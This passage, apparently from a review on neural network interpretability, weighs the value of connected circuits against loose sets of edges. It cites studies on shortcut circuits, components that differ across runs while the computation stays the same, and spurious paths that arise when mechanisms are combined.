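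### What connectedness is worth

One view is that a connected circuit is useful even if it is no more faithful, because a reader can follow it as a sequence of steps. Loose edges contribute nothing in the usual faithfulness test, so anyone who tries to explain them will be misled. By contrast, He and colleagues discovered their network's shortcut for reachability by reading a connected circuit of 11 edges.

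A description of what each step in a circuit does may also be more stable than a list of its heads or neurons, because different components can carry out the same steps. In one of Sheng and Fu's examples, both the normal and the sparse model read information late in the input, used queries and keys to determine where to attend, copied a small group of values and passed them to MLPs that raised the right answer's logits. The two models used different components to do this. Likewise, He and colleagues' networks used different neurons from one training run to the next but performed the same computation.

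This evidence is limited to small or specially trained networks and a few selected examples. None of the studies discussed here tests whether people understand connected circuits better or predict a model's behaviour more accurately after reading one.

The opposing view is that connectedness makes an arbitrary choice look like a mechanism. Path completion would return a connected circuit even from random scores, and the three-edge circuit shows that a clear and fairly accurate path can be misleading. Given Chen and colleagues' results, a search may also have stopped at just one of many circuits that pass the test.

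Mixed mechanisms are a particular problem for readers who follow paths. Combining two connected circuits always gives another connected circuit, because every edge is still on its original complete path, but the combination can also contain new paths. For example, if one mechanism uses *p*→*m*→*q* and another uses *r*→*m*→*w*, the combined circuit also contains *p*→*m*→*w* and *r*→*m*→*q*. These new paths might not be part of either mechanism, and the graph doesn't distinguish them from the paths that are.

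Most of the evidence for the opposing view comes from language models, and much of it depends on weak tests or on using zeros as replacement values. It is also evidence against unconnected circuits, which are no more likely to be unique. Leaving disconnected edges in a circuit would make it harder to follow without making it less arbitrary.

For language models, a connected circuit is best treated as a hypothesis about the order of steps. Its advantage over a loose set of edges is that a researcher can test each step. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should no longer score "Mary" above the other name when both names appear twice. If the full model still scores "Mary" higher in those sentences, it must be using something the path leaves out.
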